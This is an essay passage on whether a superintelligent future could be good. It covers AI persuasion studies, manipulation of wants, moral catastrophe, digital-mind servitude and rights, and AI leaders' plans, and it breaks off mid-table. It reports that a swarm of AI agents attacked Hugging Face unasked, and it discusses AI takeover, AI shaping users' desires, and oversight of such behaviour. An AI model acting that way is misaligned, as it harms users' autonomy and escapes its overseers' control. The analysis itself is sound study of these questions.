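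The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In the remaining experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

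Hackenburg and colleagues also found a likely reason the AI systems were more persuasive than the coached debaters. The systems wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' speed and reply length, they made about 12 claims and their advantage disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

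Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the shift from the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy, and a view on a policy is much easier to change than a wish to have children or to live near one's sister. But each conversation lasted only about 14 minutes, and nobody has tested what years of daily conversation with the same system would do.

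### Tests for wants and what a better persuader would do to them

Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether a want is a person's own. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), suggested asking whether the want would survive if the person thought about all the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly. If Ines would give up sorting buttons on learning how she came to like it, her want fails this test. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition relies on a similar idea.

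Brandt wanted people to reflect on facts without anybody pushing them. In practice, somebody has to choose which facts to present first, which to repeat and when to stop. Through these choices alone, a superintelligence could lead many people to whichever conclusion it preferred without lying. Society could improve the test by having independent machines argue opposite sides. If Ines endorsed the buttons after hearing one machine and rejected them after hearing the other, her endorsement would show little about what she really wanted. But the machines would have to be equally capable and independent of each other, and she could not check either condition herself.

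Elster suggested a test that depends on freedom rather than information. If a person wants to do something and is free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped the want. This test detects sour grapes, but it would not detect a machine that left every option open while changing what people wanted. People also use the freedom to leave less often than one might expect. Half of De Brigard's students said they would stay in a machine even if a rich life in Monaco awaited them outside, and people who had grown up inside would probably be even more reluctant to leave.

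The freedom would be more useful if people regularly spent time away from the machine before making large decisions. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed suggests that a few months apart would now undo most of the effect of a single conversation. A society could require this safeguard by law before votes on its constitution or permanent changes to a person's mind. It would be weaker against habits and attachments formed over decades, and it would fail if people could no longer manage a few months on their own.

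Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a third approach in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence, which gets around a person's ability to make a conscious decision. On their view, a machine may try to change someone's mind as long as it does so openly. But openness gives people only limited protection. People buy products even when they know they are seeing an advertisement, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

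A superintelligence would also find it hard to avoid steering people. A friend who recommends a book has little idea how it will affect the reader ten years later. If a machine could predict this, then each time Ines asked for a book, it would know what kind of person each suggestion would help her become. Choosing at random would not help her much, and asking her what kind of person she wants to be would not solve the problem, because earlier suggestions would have influenced her answer.

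A more realistic rule would let the machine foresee how its answers will affect people's wants, but forbid it to choose answers for that effect unless those people have asked it to. Engineers could then look for violations in how the machine works and what its makers trained it to do, instead of relying on users whose wants may already have changed. They can't do this reliably even with present systems. If they learned how, they could tell Ines whether the machine chose its answers to make her want the buttons, but she would still have to decide whether to keep wanting them.

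## Whether a pleasant world could hide a serious wrong

A society could control its machines, give everyone something worth doing and avoid altering what people want, and its contented members could still be doing something terrible. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves. A critic looking for this kind of failure in an imagined society has to consider more than the people who enjoy living there.

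### Ongoing moral catastrophes

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that present-day society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. Linch (2019), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, lists three conditions for a moral catastrophe. It must be serious, closer to slavery than to an insult. It must be large, so a single wrongful execution does not count. And much of society must share responsibility for it, through action or inaction.

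Williams's inductive argument is that most societies, past and present, have been unknowingly guilty of such wrongs, so ours probably is too. His disjunctive argument is that current practices could be horribly wrong in many separate ways, and even if each is unlikely, the chance that at least one is real is much higher. With ten independent possibilities at 5% each, for example, that chance is about 40%. In a footnote, he imagines experiments proving that the right half of every human brain is a separate conscious mind that suffers and can hardly ever express itself.

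One weakness of the inductive argument is that it judges past societies by present values. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts could say the argument shows only that later generations will disapprove of this one. But people can also go wrong by their own standards. For example, someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt animals for fun may be mistaken about whether fish feel pain. A superintelligence might correct many such mistakes, but it would also enable people to do new things before anyone had time to discover what was wrong with them.

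*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses "moral catastrophe" more broadly, for any sufficiently large loss of value, even if nobody did wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with very different moral views should all think the present world is in one. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, a cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and a socialist sees extreme inequality. These people disagree about the remedy, and a moderate may reject all three descriptions. The paper's own strongest example is farming, in which tens of billions of animals live in misery each year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Most people who eat the animals, however, don't feel that they are living through a catastrophe.

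### The common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare possible futures with the best feasible one, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly great future has at least 50%. They define these percentages by gambles. For example, a future is worth half as much as the best if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of extinction.

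They then describe a future that many people would consider about as good as possible. In their common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live on Earth or elsewhere, "all wonderfully happy". They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

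Even this society could be missing most of the value it might have had. Besides choosing the wrong theory of wellbeing, its members could make mistakes such as these:

- They might stay in one solar system when billions of galaxies could have held equally happy people.
- They might allow some suffering for the sake of freedom, although suffering should have counted for far more.
- They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.
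- They might fill the future with nearly identical lives, each excellent, when variety was part of what made life valuable.
- They might let whoever reached the stars first keep them, or share them equally and find that many owners wasted their share.
- They might make permanent choices before thinking hard about their values.

Trying too hard to avoid such errors could itself be an error. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society might become so meddling and afraid of mistakes that it stifles the freedom it needs for progress.

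Some of the mistakes on this list have victims, such as allowing unnecessary suffering. Others do not. If a society leaves distant galaxies empty, nobody exists there to complain, and many philosophers would deny that it has wronged anyone. An author who wants to avoid a dystopia should worry mainly about the mistakes with victims. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, Moorhouse warns against hearing "a tiny fraction of the best" as "barren". The joy and freedom in such a world would be real, and it could still be far better than the present one.

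### A model with five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to explain how one flaw could remove most of a future's value. In the model, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the product averages (1/2)^*N*. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat here as the best feasible, is worth 0.48.

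A mostly great future would therefore need a value above 0.24. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say how many futures reach this, but it follows from their assumptions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with a known distribution, and the chance that the product of five factors exceeds *x* is

1 − *x*(1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *x*.

For *x* = 0.24, *t* is about 1.43 and the bracketed term is about 4.10, so the chance is about 1.5%. If the best feasible future is instead at the 99.99th percentile, as in their formal definition, it is worth about 0.64 and about 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

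This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Only the average in the table's first row comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill, and the other figures are further calculations. A "mostly great" future is one worth at least half as much as the future at the 99.9th percentile under the same assumptions.

| Assumption | Average value | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors, multiplied | 0.03 | 1.5% |
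| Five factors that always rise and fall together, multiplied | 0.17 | 13% |
| Five independent factors that never fall below 0.8, multiplied | 0.59 | 98% |
| Five independent factors, averaged | 0.50 | 69% |

In the second row, all five factors are the same number *u*, and the average of *u*⁵ is 1/6. Something like this might happen if a society's institutions made all its decisions better or all of them worse. The third row shows what would happen if wealth and good advice ruled out very bad scores. The model therefore shows that good futures are rare if a society can fail badly on one issue while doing well on the others, and if that failure spoils the rest. The model alone cannot show that these conditions hold.

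Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of somebody whose life is going well except for severe depression or chronic pain. That one problem can bring their wellbeing close to that of an ordinary life, because it spoils everything else they do. The argument is convincing for one person but less so for a society, because a friendship between two people is still valuable if a factory across town mistreats its workers. Adding up the good and bad in separate lives may be more accurate for a society, and a future could then be very bad for some of its members without being worthless overall.

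The model also makes it harder to know what to do. Perfecting one of the five factors would double the value of the average future, but only to 1/16. With a hundred factors, perfecting one would hardly matter. Protecting a process that might get all of them right, such as open debate, could then be better than campaigning about any single factor.

### Fussy and easygoing views

How hard eutopia is to reach also depends on how strict a moral view is. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if a wide range of futures are close to the best by its standards, and fussy if only a narrow range are. Their example of a fussy view is one on which fewer than 1% of futures would be mostly great if people tried no harder than they do today to find and bring about the best one. Their five-factor model is close to this 1% threshold.

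The plausible views that are hardest to satisfy are those on which value grows in proportion to resources, such as the view that twice as many happy people are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To come close to the best possible future, people would also have to use the other galaxies in almost exactly the right way, because the best use of matter and energy may be far more valuable than an ordinary good use.

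The best case for an easygoing view uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's own definition of value. Given a choice between the common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction, most people would surely choose the common-sense utopia. This suggests they value it at more than 60% of eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply in a footnote that an outcome can be better to hope for and still be wrong to choose, because nobody should take such risks with other people's lives. This explains some of the reluctance, but many people would not hope for the gamble even if an asteroid, rather than a person, imposed it.

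This preference makes sense on an easygoing view if value has a ceiling, so that a very good society is already near it and more galaxies add little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most ceilings do not help. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, anything humanity does is a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range value again rises almost in proportion to resources. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the difference that humanity makes.

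The view then needs a rule for combining good and bad things. If it counts them separately, with a ceiling on each, a civilisation spread over all the reachable stars could lose half its value because of one star system's worth of misery. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the view really is easygoing, but it has a strange implication. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness could cancel out, and adding one utopia around a single star would then make that future mostly great.

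These objections are serious, but they leave out some views that many people hold. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that can rank any two futures. Someone might think that a small, happy civilisation and a vast one are good in different ways, and that neither is better. On such a view, there may be no single narrow target to miss. Someone who sees no reason to create extra happy people would not worry about the empty galaxies. Much of the fussiness comes from caring about scale, but readers who do not care about scale can still worry about the other mistakes.

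Someone who is unsure which moral view is right cannot easily average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The bold plan looks either much better than the cautious one or much worse than extinction, depending on how they put different moral views on a common scale. An author who defends a bold plan with a calculation like this should say which scale the calculation uses.

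### Whether people would find a narrow target

Even if the best futures are a small fraction of the possible ones, people might still reach one by aiming for it. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers have found some of them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether people might reach one of the best futures, either because most people come to share the right values or because groups with different values bargain with each other.

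People already agree that health and wealth are good, in large part because both help with almost any aim. Once everyone had both, they would have to decide what to do with them, and a hedonist and a lover of knowledge would want different things. The essay compares moral reflection to a long walk. Two people who start together will still be close after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction may have taken them far apart.

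Past moral progress is also weak evidence that people will converge on the truth, since people judge that progress by the values it produced. Some of it came from pressure. The US government pressed the Mormon church to give up polygamy, and the church did so in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation. Some came because the victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do any of that, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day.

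Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find arguments nobody has thought of, but people might not follow their advice. In an example from Forethought, someone buys a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, the buyer might conclude that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, but few people would return the present for that reason. If there are moral truths, they may be as unwelcome as this conclusion. If there are none, people with different starting points would be unlikely to all reach exactly the same view.

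Compromise is more promising. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Tomasik (2013) had earlier argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control. Bargains could also protect beings that most people care little about. If treating digital minds well took few resources, the minority who cared about them could offer everyone else something in return for doing it.

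Forethought expects several problems with such bargains. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the right values. A majority could ban what a minority cares about most. Bargaining also allows threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover paid. If people carried out even a small share of their threats, they could destroy much of the future's value. And two groups that both want every galaxy for different purposes have little to trade.

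The essay reports that MacAskill's personal estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, was once less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. A reader in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why people should aim for a target they will probably miss instead of making society better at improving itself. An author who agrees could promise a society that is good at noticing its mistakes, without claiming to know what the best future contains.

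Compromise also protects a group only if its members have something to bargain with or somebody else pays on their behalf. Charity may not be enough, since Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of the income their wealth could earn. In a society with superintelligence, the beings most likely to need charity may be the ones doing that society's work.

### Willing servants

In the common-sense utopia, machines would presumably supply the food, houses and medicine for a hundred billion people. If the machines have no experiences or interests, this is no worse than using a dishwasher. But nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a machine has them, and the number of machines could be very large. Suppose each person relied on a hundred machines, and each machine had a 5% chance of mattering as much as a person. The expected number of machines that mattered that much would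 be 500 billion, five times the number of people.

If those workers suffered, the society would be a dystopia for most of its inhabitants. The common-sense utopia rules this out by definition, so the harder question is whether people could wrong machines that were happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several ways they might. The machines might be much worse off than they could have been. Switching them off or heavily altering them might kill them. The inequality between them and people might be unjust. Owning a being that matters morally might also be wrong, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work.

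In "Designing People to Serve" (2012), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it could be permissible to design people, artificial or organic, who by nature want to do tasks that others find unpleasant. Humans don't choose their deepest desires either, since these come from genes and upbringing. A machine that loves doing laundry would be doing what it most wants to do, unlike many human workers. Its design also doesn't deprive it of a different life, because without that design it would never have existed.

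Petersen's argument about existence can't settle the matter by itself, because it would also justify creating a child to be a slave. In a 1982 example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple agree to have a child whom a rich man will keep as a slave. The child's life will be worth living, and without the agreement the child would not exist, but most people think the couple and the rich man have done something terrible. A defender of willing servants can answer that the child will hate being a slave, while the laundry machine will love its work. The argument then has to rest on the machine's desires, which its makers designed.

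Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to such designs in "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020). They imagine a conscious machine that its makers send into the sun to collect data, and that is delighted to die for the mission. They still object because they think its makers should have designed it to value its own life properly. They propose that any machine that deserves as much moral consideration as a person should have enough self-respect to recognise this, and enough freedom to adopt values other than those it started with.

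Adam Bales argues in "Against Willing Servitude" (2025) that if a machine matters morally, designing it to be a willing servant would violate its autonomy, even if it were happy. Parents also shape their children's desires, but good parents want their children to be able to refuse the life planned for them. A manufacturer that sells household servants has a strong reason to make sure they can't refuse.

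The usual tests for whether a want is someone's own do not settle this, because if designers made the love of laundry deep enough, it would survive any amount of information and reflection. The designers' power is easier to object to. People who think that even a kindly superintelligence would dominate them should also worry about holding the same power over a machine. A hedonist would object on a happy servant's behalf only if it could have been happier.

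Freedom for machines also conflicts with safety. To make a superintelligence safe, its makers want it to care reliably about people. If they let it reconsider its values, as Schwitzgebel and Garza propose, it might stop caring. The conflict is smaller for a household robot that could do little harm by changing its mind. It is also smaller if people ask a machine not to hurt them, as they ask of one another, rather than to devote its whole existence to their comfort.

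A society could try to avoid the question by building only machines that clearly have no experiences. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend against creating machines whose moral status is unclear. This policy is safest for the machines, but it might rule out some of the most capable systems if nobody could show that they lacked experiences. A utopia that depended on those systems would have to give up what they provide or accept the risk of wronging them.

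Designers could also unintentionally hide the wrong from everyone. Forethought points out that people could design digital minds never to complain, even if their servitude was bad for them. Their silence would then not be evidence that they were content. Their owners might ask an AI adviser whether the digital minds were content, but the company that trained the adviser might also sell the digital minds' labour.

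### Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a city whose happiness depends on one child's suffering. The people of Omelas are intelligent and peaceful, and have no king or slaves. The child sits hungry and neglected in a locked basement room, and sometimes begs to be let out. Everyone knows about the child, and knows that the city's happiness and good harvests would end if anyone cleaned, fed or comforted it. Most accept this after some tears. A few walk out of the city, each alone, and never come back.

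Judged only by its happiness minus its misery, Omelas is a nearly perfect society. Readers who reject it seem to think that some things are wrong to do to a child, however many others benefit. A utopia with digital minds could fail for the same reason, but its victims might outnumber the people they served and, unlike the child in Omelas, might never beg for release.

The citizens of Omelas also know that their happiness depends on a child's suffering. In a society that relied on machines, people might honestly disagree about whether there was a victim at all, which would make the arrangement much easier to live with. The people who leave Omelas do nothing for the child. Similarly, someone in a machine utopia who refused to own servants would avoid taking part in any wrong, but the machines would go on working for everyone else.

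The bargain in the story is stricter than any that engineers are likely to face. Omelas would lose everything if anyone gave the child even a kind word. A society that discovered that its machines disliked their work could try to redesign the work, give them time off or pay them. It might become less rich, but it would not have to ruin everyone else to relieve the machines' misery. An author can therefore ask how much of the promised abundance would remain if the machines turned out to matter morally and people had to treat them well.

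### Rights that could end human self-government

People might respond to these worries by giving digital minds the same rights as everyone else, including the vote. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this could be just as serious a mistake. Digital minds could multiply much faster than people and soon cast most of the votes. If a million had the vote and their number doubled every year, there would be more than eight billion after 13 years. Digital minds would then decide how society was run, and people would have lost control of it legally and peacefully.

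Whether this would be a loss depends partly on whether human values have a special importance. Someone who thinks they do may see the result as the end of almost everything worthwhile, while someone who thinks all minds count equally may see an ordinary democracy in which humans have become a minority. But the second person should also worry that giving every copy of a program a vote would give too much power to whoever makes the copies. A company could win an election by copying a program that agreed with it.

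A society could protect digital minds in other ways, for example by forbidding cruelty, requiring a good reason to delete a mind, and letting minds quit their jobs. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, partly so that the systems have more to gain from cooperating with people. These rights would not include a vote, but machines that worked faster than people and kept their wages might eventually own most of the economy, and could use that wealth to influence the government. Limiting how fast anyone may create digital minds would reduce both dangers, though it would also keep some happy minds from existing.

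Mistakes in either direction could be hard to reverse. If digital minds held most of the votes, people would probably need their consent to take the vote away. A society could grant the vote later, after it understood the machines better, but it could not undo any suffering they had already been through. This supports protecting digital minds from cruelty early, while people are still unsure whether they can suffer, and waiting much longer before giving them a share in government.

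## Whether the path is acceptable

Judging a plan for reaching a good society with superintelligence means asking who chooses the path, who bears its risks and who receives its benefits, as well as whether the resulting society is good. Similarly, a dam may light a city for a hundred years, but to judge it we also need to know who decided to flood the valley behind it, who lost their homes, and whether any of them got electricity. Popper feared that people who believe in an ideal society will excuse almost anything done to reach it. With superintelligence, some of the danger falls on everyone alive, including billions of people whom nobody has asked.

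People can't agree to a risk unless they know what they stand to gain from it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes people who warn about AI for mentioning its benefits only in vague phrases such as "curing disease". The one exception it names is an essay by a man whose company is building the machines.

### Amodei's compressed century

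Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, described a good future in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He first explained why he had said so little about one. He disliked hearing company leaders talk about life after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to treat technical goals as religious ones. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist for his own product. Finally, he thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did. This last reason is convenient for AI developers, because it implies that they don't need permission to build something that is coming anyway.

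Amodei imagines AI that is cleverer than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His most detailed argument is about biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. Cells would still take days to grow, so he doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, but he thinks it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

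That could mean an end to most diseases and most mental illness, and perhaps a doubled lifespan. Amodei says all of this could easily be wrong. His argument about discoveries is plausible, but weaker for treatments whose effects take decades to appear, such as those against ageing.

Amodei sees no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. He proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its opponents were better off accepting too. Amodei says much more about which states should be strongest than about what would restrain the coalition's own leaders or the companies that supplied them, although obedient machines could help either to seize power. People outside the coalition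 would also have no part in setting the terms.

Amodei is more openly uncertain about distribution. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI did little for poor countries. He is less confident that AI can fix this inequality than that it can invent cures. He also expects the present economy to stop making sense once machines do nearly everything cheaply. He mentions a large universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people, but admits that nobody has yet thought of a good answer. Workers who would lose their wages are therefore being asked to accept the risk before anyone can tell them what they would live on.

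He concedes that his vision contains "values and political choices that not everyone will agree with", but thinks simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy lead most people to roughly the same place. Even if he is right, people who want the same future may disagree about how much danger to accept to reach it, or to reach it ten years sooner.

### Altman and Zuckerberg

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already started, and that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He expected that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, he wrote, but the world would grow rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before.

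Altman proposed solving the alignment problem first, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He wanted users to have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society, and urged the world to start discussing those limits soon. He did not say who would prevent the concentration, or what would happen if the machines arrived before society had set the limits. Between his two steps, the companies would also hold the most capable systems while nobody else could check them. And if the takeoff has started, people can still discuss the limits, but it is too late to discuss whether the takeoff should begin.

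Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave a different answer on distribution in "Personal Superintelligence" (July 2025). He said unnamed rivals wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity live on a dole. Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to help with their own goals, probably through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

Users would have an assistant but no share in the system behind it, and little power over it, because Meta would still train it, run its computers and be able to change how it behaved. Zuckerberg did not explain how people would earn a living if employers could also use such machines. He promised that Meta would be careful about which systems it released for anyone to copy, which leaves that decision to Meta. The glasses would also record the people their wearers met without their consent.

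### The stage that most visions skip

Altman and Zuckerberg both spend most of their essays on life after the machines arrive. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most of the visions it surveys, including the academic ones, also lack a theory of transition. The paper describes a dangerous window in which AI is improving quickly, and perhaps doing much of its own research, while the institutions for coordinating it are unfinished and it is unsettled who will hold power. Company leaders tend to promise cured diseases and cheap energy, and postpone the question of who governs.

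One danger in this period is a last scramble among rivals for the lead. Suppose two rival governments expect AI to make everybody rich within five years. They then have little reason to fight over a disputed oilfield. But if they also think that whoever leads at that point may set the rules permanently, they may see this as their last chance to get ahead and take risks they would normally avoid.

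The survey wants future work to name the actors and institutions that would bring a vision about, and the order in which they would act. An author who took this advice would have to explain at least:

- what developers may build next, and what evidence of safety they need first
- who can stop them, and how outsiders would know if they cheated
- why a rival would not gain by ignoring the rules
- what people would live on while machines took over their work
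- how people who object, including those in other countries, could affect the decision
- which steps people could still reverse if they went badly

No author could answer all of this with confidence, and a detailed plan for unpredictable events might soon be useless. But an author can admit uncertainty and still say who should decide when the plan fails. Who decides matters more during this window than in the finished society, because decisions made then may determine which society people get.

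### What Amodei's later essays add

Amodei began to fill this gap in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He asks readers to imagine advising a state on its security when a new country of 50 million geniuses appears around 2027. He says they should worry that the geniuses have hostile goals, that terrorists will use them, or that a dictator or company will use them to seize power. Even peaceful geniuses might put most people out of work, or change the world too quickly for it to stay stable. In a later passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he names AI companies as a source of risk, which he had not done so plainly in 2024.

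At first he favoured only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, because regulations often backfire and some of the people they bind may be right to doubt the risks. By June he wanted the government to require safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also proposed capital accounts, a larger safety net and wage insurance, which normally pays workers part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. These proposals begin to address the problem of the worker who loses her wage, but they are designed for one country and would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American company's machine.

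In September Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

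1. Companies would give independent evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, if they could verify them.

A sequel followed on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) describes the sequel's proposals for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

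These essays answer several questions the earlier visions left out, such as who can stop a developer and how outsiders would know about cheating. They are weaker on consent. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". On that view, the public could influence how fast companies build superintelligence, but not whether they build it. A society that really chose its path would have to be free to choose the permanent ban that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed.

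Amodei's main argument against a pause is that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If he is right, a country that stopped alone would still face the danger and would have less influence over it. This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it does not apply to a ban that every capable country joined. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether countries could verify such a ban.

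### Whether the builders should choose

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the whole project in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they think drive the race to build AGI. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the promise of utopia lets companies harm people now while talking about safety and the benefit of humanity. Their examples include low-paid workers who label disturbing material and artists whose work companies have used without permission. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead.

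Members of the movements have objected mostly to the history. In 2023, James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored transhumanism's left-wing tradition. The writer Ozy Brennan, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, replied that the label groups together people who disagree. They do disagree, since Yudkowsky, who belongs to the bundle by any account, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

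These replies weaken the claim about motives, but the complaint about present harm does not depend on that claim. A company that underpays the people who label its data wrongs them, regardless of which ideas influenced its founders. A cure for cancer in 2035 would not compensate a worker who died in 2030, or one who can't afford the cure. An author can therefore check whether a vision requires someone to remedy such harms now or relies on future abundance to make up for them.

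Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, makes a narrower objection that doesn't depend on a theory about ideology. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself when Anthropic was leading that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. This concern applies even if executives are sincere, because they can still have too much power.

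Amodei's sequel offers a reply of sorts by describing a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has given up revenue and part of its lead for its mission. This may well make the industry safer. But the pressure comes from engineers, customers and journalists, and a farmer in Bolivia who faces the same risk can't apply it. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the field and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind, so a critic could conclude that Anthropic should accept second place.

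Another critic, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks Amodei wants too much regulation. He accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would crush smaller competitors. OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site, reports his claim that the company wanted the law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks said a start-up that merely adjusted a smaller model would then bear the full regulatory burden. If his account of the lobbying is accurate, this is a sensible objection to the threshold. Legislators could address it by raising the threshold, but they would still have to decide whether the largest companies should slow down.

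### What a delay would cost

Slowing down also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *Positive visions for AI* (2024), Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder point out that more than 50 million people a year die against their will, and conclude that medicine should reach its limit as fast as possible.

In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), Bostrom tries to weigh these deaths against the risk of catastrophe. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without a great medical advance. In his simplest case, people have an average of 40 years left if nobody ever builds superintelligence. If somebody builds it and it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich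 country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building it gives each person an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 as long as *p* is below about 97%. The first row of the table is Bostrom's case, and the other rows show how the highest acceptable risk falls if the medicine is less effective.

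| Years left if it goes well | Highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting |
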